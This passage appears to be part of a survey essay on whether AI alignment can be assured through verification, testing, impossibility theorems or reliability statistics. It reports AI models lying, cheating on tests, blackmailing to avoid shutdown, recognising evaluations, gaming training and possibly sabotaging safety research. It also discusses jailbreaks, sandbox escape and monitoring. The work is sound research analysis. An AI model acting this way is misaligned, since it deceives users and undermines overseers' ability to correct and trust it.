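ARIA changed course because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of deployment. It didn't report that gatekeepers had failed in trials, so the change doesn't refute the original idea, but it does remove much of the planned test. ARIA had also hoped that developers might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available, and it now considers that hope falsified. Gatekeepers can't protect against openly available models if people run those models without them.

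Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because the world to be modelled is largely the computer itself, which people designed and documented. Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified components, including seL4, a small operating-system core, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The main obstacle was the labour required. The original proof of seL4 covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years, including work on tools. AI-written proofs could greatly reduce this labour.

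Success would show that verification can keep up with the amount of code AI now writes. It would be weak evidence that anyone can model a hospital or an economy well enough to certify what an AI system does there. For scientific models of the climate or of epidemics, Ammann herself suggests that verifiers may have to check consistency rather than correctness. She also lists as an open question how aligned and reliable AI agents must be to do most of the formal work. Agents could write proofs without being trusted, because a small program checks each proof. But if they help write the specification and the world model, people have to find their mistakes.

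## The view that testing and iteration are enough

Companies train large language models without waiting for any of these theories. They test a model, let a limited number of people use it, fix what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes this approach as standardised measurement, open-minded experiment and testing. Some researchers think this cycle will probably be enough to keep much more capable systems aligned without a deep theory.

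### Engineering before theory

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712. In 1824, after engineers had spent a century improving such engines by trial and measurement, Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how efficient they could be. Central banks operated for centuries before anyone had a theory of macroeconomics. Deep learning researchers also kept the designs and training methods that did well in experiments, usually before anyone could explain why they worked.

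Theory that comes too early may also address the wrong kind of system. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, Decker recalls that people who worried about AI in the 2000s identified the basic problems but didn't foresee machine learning, and imagined AI as a discrete program that was an agent. He doubts that anyone can align a technology by theorising about it before it exists, and expects developers to test AI systems and patch particular problems.

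History only partly supports this view. Turing's theory of computation came before general-purpose computers. Early machines were also useful long before they were safe. In 1865, for example, the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,000 people. Engineers could learn from such disasters because none was bad enough to stop people from trying again. Applying the same method to AI assumes that its failures will be survivable too.

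### Shah, Wentworth and Demski on proofs and tests

Rohin Shah defended that assumption in a 2019 discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. He was unsure whether it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof of safety, but he rejected the claim that doing so would almost inevitably end in catastrophe. He expected smaller failures with the same underlying cause to occur before any failure that could threaten humanity, and he expected people to notice, understand and fix them. He also pointed out that other engineers rely on extensive testing, such as wind tunnels for rockets and crash tests for cars.

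John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, replied that he knew of no engineering discipline that gets most of its confidence from tests. Engineers start from principles they understand, and use tests to catch simple mistakes or overlooked phenomena. They also add safety margins, such as making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to double in an AI system. Wentworth cared about proofs mainly as evidence of understanding. Once programmers know exactly what it means for a list to be sorted, proving that a sorting program works takes little extra effort, and he expected the same of alignment. Shah doubted that "deception" has a clean definition of that kind. Without one, proof is very hard, but testing is still feasible because people can recognise clear examples of deception.

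Medicine is a better precedent for Shah's view than rocketry. People took aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and regulators still approve drugs based on trials when the mechanism is uncertain. But an AI system, unlike a drug, might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, thought new kinds of failure might appear at about human level, when a system can understand its own training. A system might pursue a good proxy for what people want and behave well until it became capable enough to find the proxy's loopholes. He wanted a small set of assumptions, each very likely to be true, that together would rule out catastrophe, rather than a proof that an AI system would do good. Shah agreed that his own argument couldn't justify more than 99 percent confidence. He expected that, whatever researchers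 did, people would deploy powerful AI with less confidence than they would like, so he was more interested in which methods would help in practice.

Supporters of testing also argue that a proof can fail for reasons only an experiment would reveal. For example, a theorem might describe training as a smooth path, while real training moves in small jumps. Where the path forks, the real network could take a different branch from the one the theorem predicts. A critic of MIRI's approach argued that anyone who thinks humanity has only one try at alignment should look for ways to get more tries.

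### Values learned from human text

The strongest new argument for optimism comes from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict a vast amount of human text. Nobody knew how to teach what people value to a system like AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that language models learn a good deal about what people value from what people write, so developers can refer to ideas such as "harmless" and expect the model to understand them.

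Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who worked on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he describes himself as fairly but not fully convinced that current methods will suffice. He discusses a test by Apollo Research in which a trading agent built on ChatGPT made an illegal trade after colleagues told it that everyone was counting on it. He thinks the agent was guessing what its managers wanted. The rate of this behaviour fell almost to zero when the agent's instructions strongly discouraged it, and rose to nearly 100 percent when they encouraged it.

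He also cites a 2025 experiment by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who built a lie detector from a model's internal signals and trained the model to satisfy it. The model's rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 percent, even though it could have learned to fool the detector, which the researchers never updated during training. This is encouraging, but the researchers could tell which answers were lies. In a hard case, nobody could tell, and so nobody could check whether the detector was still working.

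Garriga-Alonso answers the objection that current models are too weak to misbehave seriously by saying that they are also too weak to hide their plans. He says their written reasoning is mostly honest and that he knows of no case in which it showed a plan to take over the world. This is a good argument about current models, but *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* observes that people trust them largely because of what they can't yet do. In a profile for the research programme MATS, Garriga-Alonso calls the alignment of current models basically solved, but says researchers have to forecast what future systems will be like and solve their problems before they arise. Such a forecast would need some theory of how those systems work.

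David Dalrymple's change of mind is more surprising, since he designed ARIA's original verification programme. In January 2026, according to Transformer, he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. He discusses his reasons with Alfour in *Dialogue* (2026), where he uses his online name, davidad. He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped what it means to be good, whereas earlier ones had only mirrored human values. He once took AlphaZero, a game-playing system, as strong evidence that strategic ability can exist without morality. He still believes it can, but now thinks the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability involves learning nearly all human concepts and making them more coherent. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical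 realism*, an exchange with Vals, he says it is unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

Dalrymple's evidence is hard for anyone else to use. He says he regained confidence in this idea by talking to language models, and that his 2024 self would have found this very suspicious. He thinks existing benchmarks are poor measures of the quality he has in mind. He also concedes that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the dialogue, answers that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and that people draw out answers that reflect their own psychology. Dalrymple may have learned something from these conversations, but a model that was gaming its training would presumably make a good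 impression in conversation too.

### Finding failures and fixing them

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, relies more on measurements. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he writes that the heavily trained models of early 2025 made him nervous. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 had record rates of deception.

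Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI model receives a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. One type of failure, called agentic misalignment, included models blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some example data, training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model, and Leike reports that the rate of agentic misalignment fell to essentially zero and stayed there. He concludes that simple interventions are very effective.

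The obvious objection is that the models may have learned to recognise the tests. Anthropic removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more aware of being evaluated. The resulting model was much less aware of evaluations and much less misaligned. If Opus 4.5's good scores had depended mainly on spotting tests, they should have got worse. This is useful evidence about one model, although it assumes that Anthropic can tell when a model suspects a test.

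Leike claims less than this section's title suggests. He hopes that iteration will produce an AI system good and trustworthy enough to do the remaining alignment research, so current methods wouldn't have to align superintelligence directly. He says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". He calls this the hard problem and says it is unsolved. His team spent much of 2025 working on how to oversee difficult tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress.

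In at least one case, the cycle has worked as Shah expected. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways the earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the training, began monitoring whole runs and then restored limited access. The method worked because the first failures were small enough to fix. The same month, its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which showed that OpenAI could not count on first failures being that small.

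### Scaling laws and planted flaws

People who favour testing still use theory, but mostly theory that summarises experiments. A scaling law, for example, is a formula fitted to results from smaller systems and used to predict the results of larger ones. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's prediction loss fell by about 11 percent with every tenfold increase in efficiently used computing power. If the trend continues, a thousandfold increase would lower the loss by about 30 percent. Developers can use the formula to plan an expensive training run without knowing why it holds.

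For alignment, the closest equivalents are the over-optimisation curves of Gao and colleagues, which predicted results well beyond the range used to choose the formula. Other trends are less reassuring. Garriga-Alonso cites FAR.AI's work on jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With it, larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, but the attacks improved faster than the defences in every model studied. FAR.AI thought scale might favour defenders in the long run, and Garriga-Alonso calls the overall result "basically a wash".

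Developers make similar inferences from small runs to large ones without a formula. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to assess models' behaviour and validate its safeguards. But any such extrapolation depends on measurements, which people can't make if they can't tell good outputs from bad ones.

Controlled demonstrations of misalignment are meant to help with this. Researchers train a model to have a known flaw, then check whether a method finds or removes it. They call these models "model organisms", after the species biologists study in the laboratory. In one experiment, researchers used invented documents to teach a model about AI systems that exploit the biases of reward models. They then trained it to show some of the habits the documents described, and it picked up the others too. This shows how a bad trait can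 spread beyond the training examples. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, hopes that good traits can spread in the same way.

### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts: alignment training, containment and monitoring. They don't cover the use of a model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

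None of the reported recommendations comes with a mathematical proof. They need different kinds of support:

| Recommendation | Purpose | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean up training tasks and penalise attempts to exploit them | Avoid rewarding cheating | Tests for known exploits; judgement that reviewers haven't missed others |
| Track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds for blocking | Keep test results meaningful | Tests, plus a judgement about where to set the threshold |
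| Hide a model's reasoning from automated graders | Avoid teaching the model to disguise it | Experiments on how training changes the reasoning |
| Use models from current training runs to attack the sandbox (the closed environment in which they run) | Find ways to escape before a model uses them | Tests, which can reveal holes but not show that none remain |
| Keep records of agents' actions in storage that allows no changes | Let people investigate incidents | The design of the storage, which engineers could partly verify; tests that the records are complete |
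| Monitor runs live and pause them when something looks wrong | Stop harm before it spreads | Tests of how many known bad actions the monitor catches |

The largest judgement is about how the safeguards combine. As in ARC's example of three rare conditions, multiplying the separate failure rates is right only if the failures are independent. A model that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the others, and testing each safeguard separately can't show whether it can. OpenAI can test the safeguards together, but only against the models and attacks it has.

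OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It adds that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on security and sandboxing during research. This account therefore supports limited confidence in a set of precautions, and much less confidence in the alignment of the models themselves.

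### Dissent inside the laboratories

Hubinger stated the opposing view in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about self-improving AI. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes him on Anthropic's position: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that the company was not clearly on track to solve it, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. A few days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

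These statements don't by themselves show that iteration will fail. Hubinger gives his reasons in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he agrees that current models are pretty well aligned. He uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from building a steam engine, through the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. If developers only have to remove bad behaviour they can detect, Hubinger puts alignment at the steam-engine level and expects them to succeed. But he thinks the evidence so far doesn't rule out the Apollo level, because developers have met only the easy versions of the main problems. When a model went wrong, it usually wrote down its bad reasoning and misbehaved openly.

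In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 5–10 percent chance that pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment, and he has since reduced this to 1–5 percent. He put the risk from long-horizon training at 20–25 percent, and it still worries him most. Training a system to run a business for months, for example, rewards it for gaining money and influence. With enough such training, it may become the kind of agent that worries Christiano, one that behaves well in training to protect its long-term goals. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that developers had done little training of this kind. They have since moved towards it, as OpenAI's long-running model shows.

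Garriga-Alonso replied to Hubinger that people "can fail at it many times and still be OK", because models improve gradually and cost too much for any one of them to give a decisive advantage. Simon Lermen disagrees with him in *Will we get alignment by default?*, arguing that there may be only one chance. Hubinger answers that a misaligned model could, without seizing power, sabotage safety research, perhaps by reversing the results of a few experiments, and help to build a successor that shared its goals. Pointing to gradual progress doesn't easily answer this objection, since each step could look harmless.

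Garriga-Alonso's solution is to have each aligned model help supervise a slightly more capable one. He cites a 2022 experiment in which people working with an unreliable language model answered questions better than the people or the model did alone. Later work on the experiment suggests that this was because they had different strengths, which may not remain true. In one task, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. The model could read all of it, but people were better at noticing when a passage didn't support the model's answer. If a model is better than people at every part of a task, this division of labour no longer helps. An aligned model would have to supply the skill that people lack, and the experiment didn't test that.

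Hubinger also worries that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between one model and the next keeps widening. Another researcher in the discussion objected that this depends on the scale used to measure capabilities. The length of tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen roughly in a straight line. Neither scale directly measures whether people and the older model can still catch the newer model's mistakes.

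### What would change each side's mind

Garriga-Alonso has named several findings that would count against his view. One is that values drift as each model helps to align the next. Another is that capabilities keep accelerating beyond one or two larger jumps. He would also be wrong if a model that seemed aligned gave people false safety research without any sign of it in its reasoning. He also predicts, though this is less essential to his view, that developers can train models against internal lie detectors and other models' assessments without teaching them to evade either. OpenAI's advice to hide reasoning from graders suggests that it doesn't want to depend on this.

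Demski said in 2019 that he could see how an empirical approach might produce safe systems if someone made a good case that every serious failure would first appear in a survivable form. A long record of small failures wouldn't be enough, because it contains only the failures that did appear early. A better test would be to predict from weaker models which new failures a stronger one will have, and then check whether it has any others.

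Researchers could already run experiments that bear on Hubinger's objections. They could give model organisms long-horizon training that rewards gaining resources, then look for hidden goals with methods that have reliably found planted ones. They could also repeat the 2022 experiment, widening the gap between supervisor and model each time and using questions whose answers the experimenters know but the supervisors don't. Hubinger would have much less reason to think that oversight gets harder with capability if supervisors kept catching the errors as the gap grew. If they caught fewer at every step, Garriga-Alonso would have to explain why the trend wouldn't continue with the next model.

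## The view that no adequate guarantee is possible

Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger disagree about how hard alignment is, but both think evidence could settle the question. Other researchers claim to have proved that some or all forms of assurance are impossible. How much such a theorem matters to developers depends on whether it concerns the worst case or the typical one, exact or approximate alignment, and every possible system or the one they have chosen to build.

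### Rice's theorem

The oldest argument comes from computability theory. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. If D were given its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

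Henry Rice extended this result in 1953. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

If "aligned" is defined in terms of behaviour, no algorithm can sort all possible AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones. The proof can be illustrated with the property "never sends the launch command". If a checker could decide whether any program has this property, it could also be used to find out whether a program P stops on an input x. The checker would be given a new program that runs P on x, ignores the result and then sends the launch command. This program sends the command if and only if P stops, so the checker's answer would reveal whether P stops, which no algorithm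 can determine in general. A similar construction works for any other non-trivial property of behaviour, including alignment.

### Choosing systems that people can check

Developers only have to verify the system they plan to use, and they can pick one that is easy to verify. Suppose the controller of a level crossing has 20 bits of memory and reads 10 on-off sensors. Memory and sensors together have 2³⁰ combinations, about a billion. A computer can work through them all, find every state the controller can reach, and confirm that no train gets a green signal while the barrier is up. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this because it concerns all programs, including those with unlimited memory.

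A checker may also answer "don't know". By Rice's theorem, a checker that always halts and never approves an unsafe program must fail to approve some safe ones. A developer who runs only approved programs will therefore never run an unsafe one, but will have to give up some useful systems.

A language model with fixed weights that reads and writes a limited amount of text always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 pieces. An agent that runs indefinitely and keeps notes in outside storage is closer to the programs in Rice's theorem, but people can still check its behaviour over a limited number of steps. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) calls such short horizons a "decidable island".

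This reply to Rice's theorem is incomplete, though. Developers choose a training procedure, which determines the weights. Nobody has shown that training can produce a network that is both as capable as developers want and easy to verify, although Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out.

### The cost of reaching agreement

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much people and AI systems would have to communicate to agree on what matters. His model has N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about the state and update them as they exchange messages. They agree when, for each objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

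He proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, the agents must exchange at least a constant times

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, whatever method of communication they use. The logarithm is easy to understand with two agents. Suppose Alice knows a score and Bob has no idea what it is. To bring his estimate within 0.01 of hers, she has to tell him which of about 50 intervals it lies in, and that takes about 6 bits. The bound charges roughly this much for every objective and every pair of agents.

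With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the required communication comes to about 66 million bits. Computers can exchange that much in seconds, but a person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit. If the 100 agents were all people communicating this way, each would have to make about 660,000 comparisons, which would take a working year at ten seconds per comparison.

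That is demanding but possible, and the resources required grow only in proportion to the number of objectives, M. It becomes infeasible if M is astronomically large, for example if people need a separate objective for every state of a complicated task. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", but this depends on how many separate objectives those values require, which the theorem doesn't determine.

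Nayebi describes his setting as a best case because the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and don't misreport their beliefs. However, he constructed the objectives and starting beliefs to be a worst case. Agents with the same beliefs and information agree without exchanging anything. A language model has learned a lot about what people think from their writing, so its starting beliefs may be much closer to ours than the agents' are to each other in his construction.

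For a restricted class of communication methods, he proves a bound that also grows with D, the number of states, multiplied by how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. A task described by 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰. He also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using at most a constant times

M × N² × D + M³ × N⁷ / (ε²δ²)

messages. The first term is the cost of finding a common set of starting beliefs, and the second doesn't depend on D at all. So differences in starting beliefs account for all of the dependence on D in this result.

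Agents with limited computing power can do much worse, needing resources that grow exponentially in D. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable somewhere in a large task space, because a finite sample includes too few of the rare, high-loss states. For the same reason, a policy trained on a reward model with a tiny average error can still fail disastrously.

He advises getting people to agree on a short list of values for each setting, or on a modest general target such as corrigibility, for which he has separate theorems. He would concentrate oversight on the safety-critical parts of the task space and test agents there over many interactions. This is sensible, but it requires knowing which parts are critical. Agreement isn't enough for safety either, since people and an AI system can agree on something false.

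### *The Alignment Trap*

*The Alignment Trap* makes a much stronger claim, that it is logically impossible to create perfectly safe AI through machine learning. Its first argument starts from the premise that people use machine learning because they can't write down every rule for complicated behaviour. To teach a system to be safe, the paper says, they would need examples that mark the boundaries of every safety rule, and to produce those examples they would need the complete rules. The last step is wrong, because people can sort photographs of dogs from photographs of wolves without being able to write down the difference, and a network can learn from their labels.

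A philosopher writing in the online magazine Persuasion argues that alignment is impossible because infinitely many rules fit any finite set of examples. Training-gaming, for instance, fits them as well as the intended behaviour does. This shows that examples alone can't guarantee what a system will do in cases nobody has labelled. But the same is true of every prediction from past data, such as the prediction that a bridge will still be standing tomorrow. A guarantee needs further assumptions about what training tends to produce, and the argument doesn't show that such assumptions can't be justified.

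The core of the preprint's claim about verification is sound. The preprint considers policies that can compute any yes-or-no function of m yes-or-no inputs. From any logical formula with m variables, one can build a policy that acts safely on exactly those input combinations that make the formula true. The policy is perfectly safe only if the formula is always true. Deciding whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time on the hardest formulas. The proof also covers any tolerated failure rate below 2⁻ᵐ, because a policy that isn't perfectly safe fails on at least one of the 2ᵐ input combinations.

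*The Alignment Trap* then places a tolerance of one in a billion inside this hard region for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because the region shrinks as m grows, and one in a billion lies inside it only when m is 29 or less. A system with 29 yes-or-no inputs has about 540 million possible input combinations, and a computer could test them all. For anything larger, this proof doesn't cover the tolerance that the preprint calls necessary.

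Another theorem states that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible weights, so training would have to hit an infinitely thin target. The proof defines a network's safety margin, requires it to be at least ε, and assumes that it varies continuously with the weights. The next step is the claim that every safe network has an unsafe one arbitrarily close to it. But if a network's margin is above ε, continuity means that all sufficiently similar networks are safe too, and together they have positive volume. Even where a safe network does have unsafe ones nearby, that doesn't prove that the safe ones have zero volume. In the preprint's own experiment, 0.372 percent of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, or about 186, had a hazard probability below its threshold, so safety in that sense was rare but did occur. Two further arguments, that training almost never reaches a safe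 policy and that finite data can't guarantee one, depend on the safe set having zero volume.

The preprint also counts possible policies. With four yes-or-no inputs there are 65,536 yes-or-no functions, and the preprint assumes that only one of them is safe. If "yes" were dangerous for only one of the 16 possible input combinations, half of the functions would be safe. The argument also doesn't account for learning. Networks can learn to identify even numbers, even though only one function does so correctly.

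Finally, the preprint claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some policy defeats them all. A technique that replaces any policy it receives with one that always refuses would be a counterexample. It would be useless but safe by the preprint's definition.

*The Alignment Trap* defends its focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable, misaligned system will search for inputs and situations that lead to harm. This is a good reason not to rely on average performance, but the verification theorem is about the policies that are hardest to check. A system that seeks out dangerous inputs isn't necessarily among the hardest to check, although it could be if its weights concealed their structure, as ARC fears.

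### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that some harmful prompts will get past any set of guardrails. He defines alignment as processing acceptable prompts and blocking unacceptable ones. He starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

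The proof follows Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It uses the statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits". If there are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, the statement is true of some of them, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer. A program can search through prompts and proofs until it finds a proof of this statement for some x, and then print x. The program's length depends on n only through the digits needed to write n down, which take about 20 bits even for n = 1,000,000. For large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits and still print x, which contradicts the statement whose proof it had found. A reliable checker therefore can't accept any such proof.

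Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". This doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about how far anyone can compress a prompt, while a guardrail has to decide whether the prompt is acceptable. A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" can classify any prompt in a single pass without measuring how compressible it is. The proof also takes its example from a set that Vassilev defines as the prompts that the policy classifies as unacceptable and blocks, so it can't show that the example gets through.

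His second theorem covers real systems, which accept prompts of limited length. Such a system has finitely many possible prompts, and someone could in principle list every unacceptable one, so incompleteness does not prevent classifying them.

He gives better reasons for doubting guardrails when he discusses language. For example, "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could be a request for history, for an academic explanation or for help with an attack. A filter can't distinguish between these from the words alone. He recommends that organisations keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies, which is good advice whether or not his theorems support it.

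### Behaviour that training leaves behind

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves a result about prompts that is much more relevant to practice. It treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved source of text, with the bad source having weight α. Training can make α very small. But a prompt acts as evidence about which source is writing, so a prompt that resembles the bad source's text makes the model more likely to continue as that source would.

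They score behaviour from −1 to +1 and assume that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number γ after any prompt. They also assume that each further sentence of the bad source's text shifts the evidence towards it by more than β on average, measured as a natural logarithm. For any α above zero, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and its length in sentences is

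(1/β) × [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4].

If α is one in a billion, ε is 0.01 and β is 1, the formula gives an attack length of 27 sentences. If further training makes the bad source another billion times rarer, the length rises to 48. Training makes the attack longer but can't rule it out without removing the bad source completely.

Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could therefore protect a well-aligned model. The result also requires a mixture of two sources in which one stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the other. Any model can be written as a mixture of two sources, but the mixture may not meet these conditions. The theorem also covers only the model, not a separate program that checks each action before it happens.

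### Which results limit practical assurance

| Result | Worst or typical case | Exact or approximate alignment | Every system or a chosen one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Worst | Exact | Every program, with no limit on memory or time |
| Lower bounds on agreement (Nayebi) | Worst objectives and beliefs, with ideal agents in the main bound | Approximate | Any group of agents; some groups and tasks need far less communication |
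| Hardness of verification (*The Alignment Trap*) | Worst | Exact, or a failure rate below 2⁻ᵐ | Every policy in a flexible class |
| Unprovable truths about prompts (Vassilev) | Worst | Neither; the statement is about compression | Every checker |
| Prompts that restore bad behaviour (Wolf and colleagues) | Worst prompt | Approximate | Any chosen model that fits the mixture assumptions |

Rice's theorem and the hardness result rule out a fast, exact test that works for every system. Developers don't need such a test if they choose a system they can check, accept that the checker will reject some safe designs, or tolerate a small failure rate. Vassilev's theorems place no limit on guardrails.

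Wolf and colleagues' result limits practical assurance because it can apply to the model a company has chosen and tested. Where its assumptions hold, a low rate of bad behaviour on ordinary prompts gives no guarantee against someone who can choose the prompt. Nayebi's argument about rare states is also a practical limit on covering a large task space by random sampling. His bound on agreement is mainly a reason to keep the list of objectives short.

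None of these theorems describes how trained networks typically behave, so none shows that a particular model is probably misaligned. They also don't rule out guarantees about narrow properties, such as the proof that a small program keeps a battery from overcharging whatever the network outputs.

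## How much confidence testing can provide

The six views disagree first about how much confidence a clean test record justifies. If tests resemble real use, statistics can give a fairly precise estimate, but the answer is very different if a model can tell when someone is testing it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it, and no use affects any other. The chance that n tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5 percent:

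(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5 percent of such test series would have no failures. Statisticians therefore call 3/n a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a rule that drug regulators use. If a side effect never appears in trials with n patients, they take 3/n as the upper limit on its risk. After trials with 1,500 patients, the limit is 1 in 500. The true risk may be much lower, so the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

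If an AI system completes three million trials without a failure, developers can infer that its failure rate is at most one in a million. At that rate, it could still fail an average of 1,000 times in a billion uses. To show that a billion uses would bring no more than one failure on average, developers would need three billion trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

The rule also assumes that someone notices every failure. If checkers catch a fraction s of failures, the bound rises to 3/(sn). For example, if they catch half, three million trials with no detected failures give a bound of two in a million. If they never catch a certain kind of failure, s is zero for that kind, and the trials give no bound on its rate.

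### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Civil aviation commonly requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic failure over 30 years.

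The same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they explain that a program with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before it fails. Seeing one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

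Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs whose failure rates had fallen as testers removed bugs, and assumed that the trend would continue. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would still have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't.

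Both papers conclude that testing can't demonstrate that software is extremely reliable before it goes into use, though neither claims that such software is impossible to build. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but people knew this only because many copies of the switches had run for a long time. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the later international standard IEC 61508 also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate such reliability before use.

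AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back after about 20 years and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they thought other doubts then became more important, such as whether engineers can trust the simulation and the procedure for judging whether outputs are correct. In hard cases, there is serious doubt about both the simulation and the procedure.

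### What prior knowledge can add

An engineer who already has good reasons to trust a system needs less evidence from tests. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much less. They start with an observer who knows nothing about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without one. After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million.

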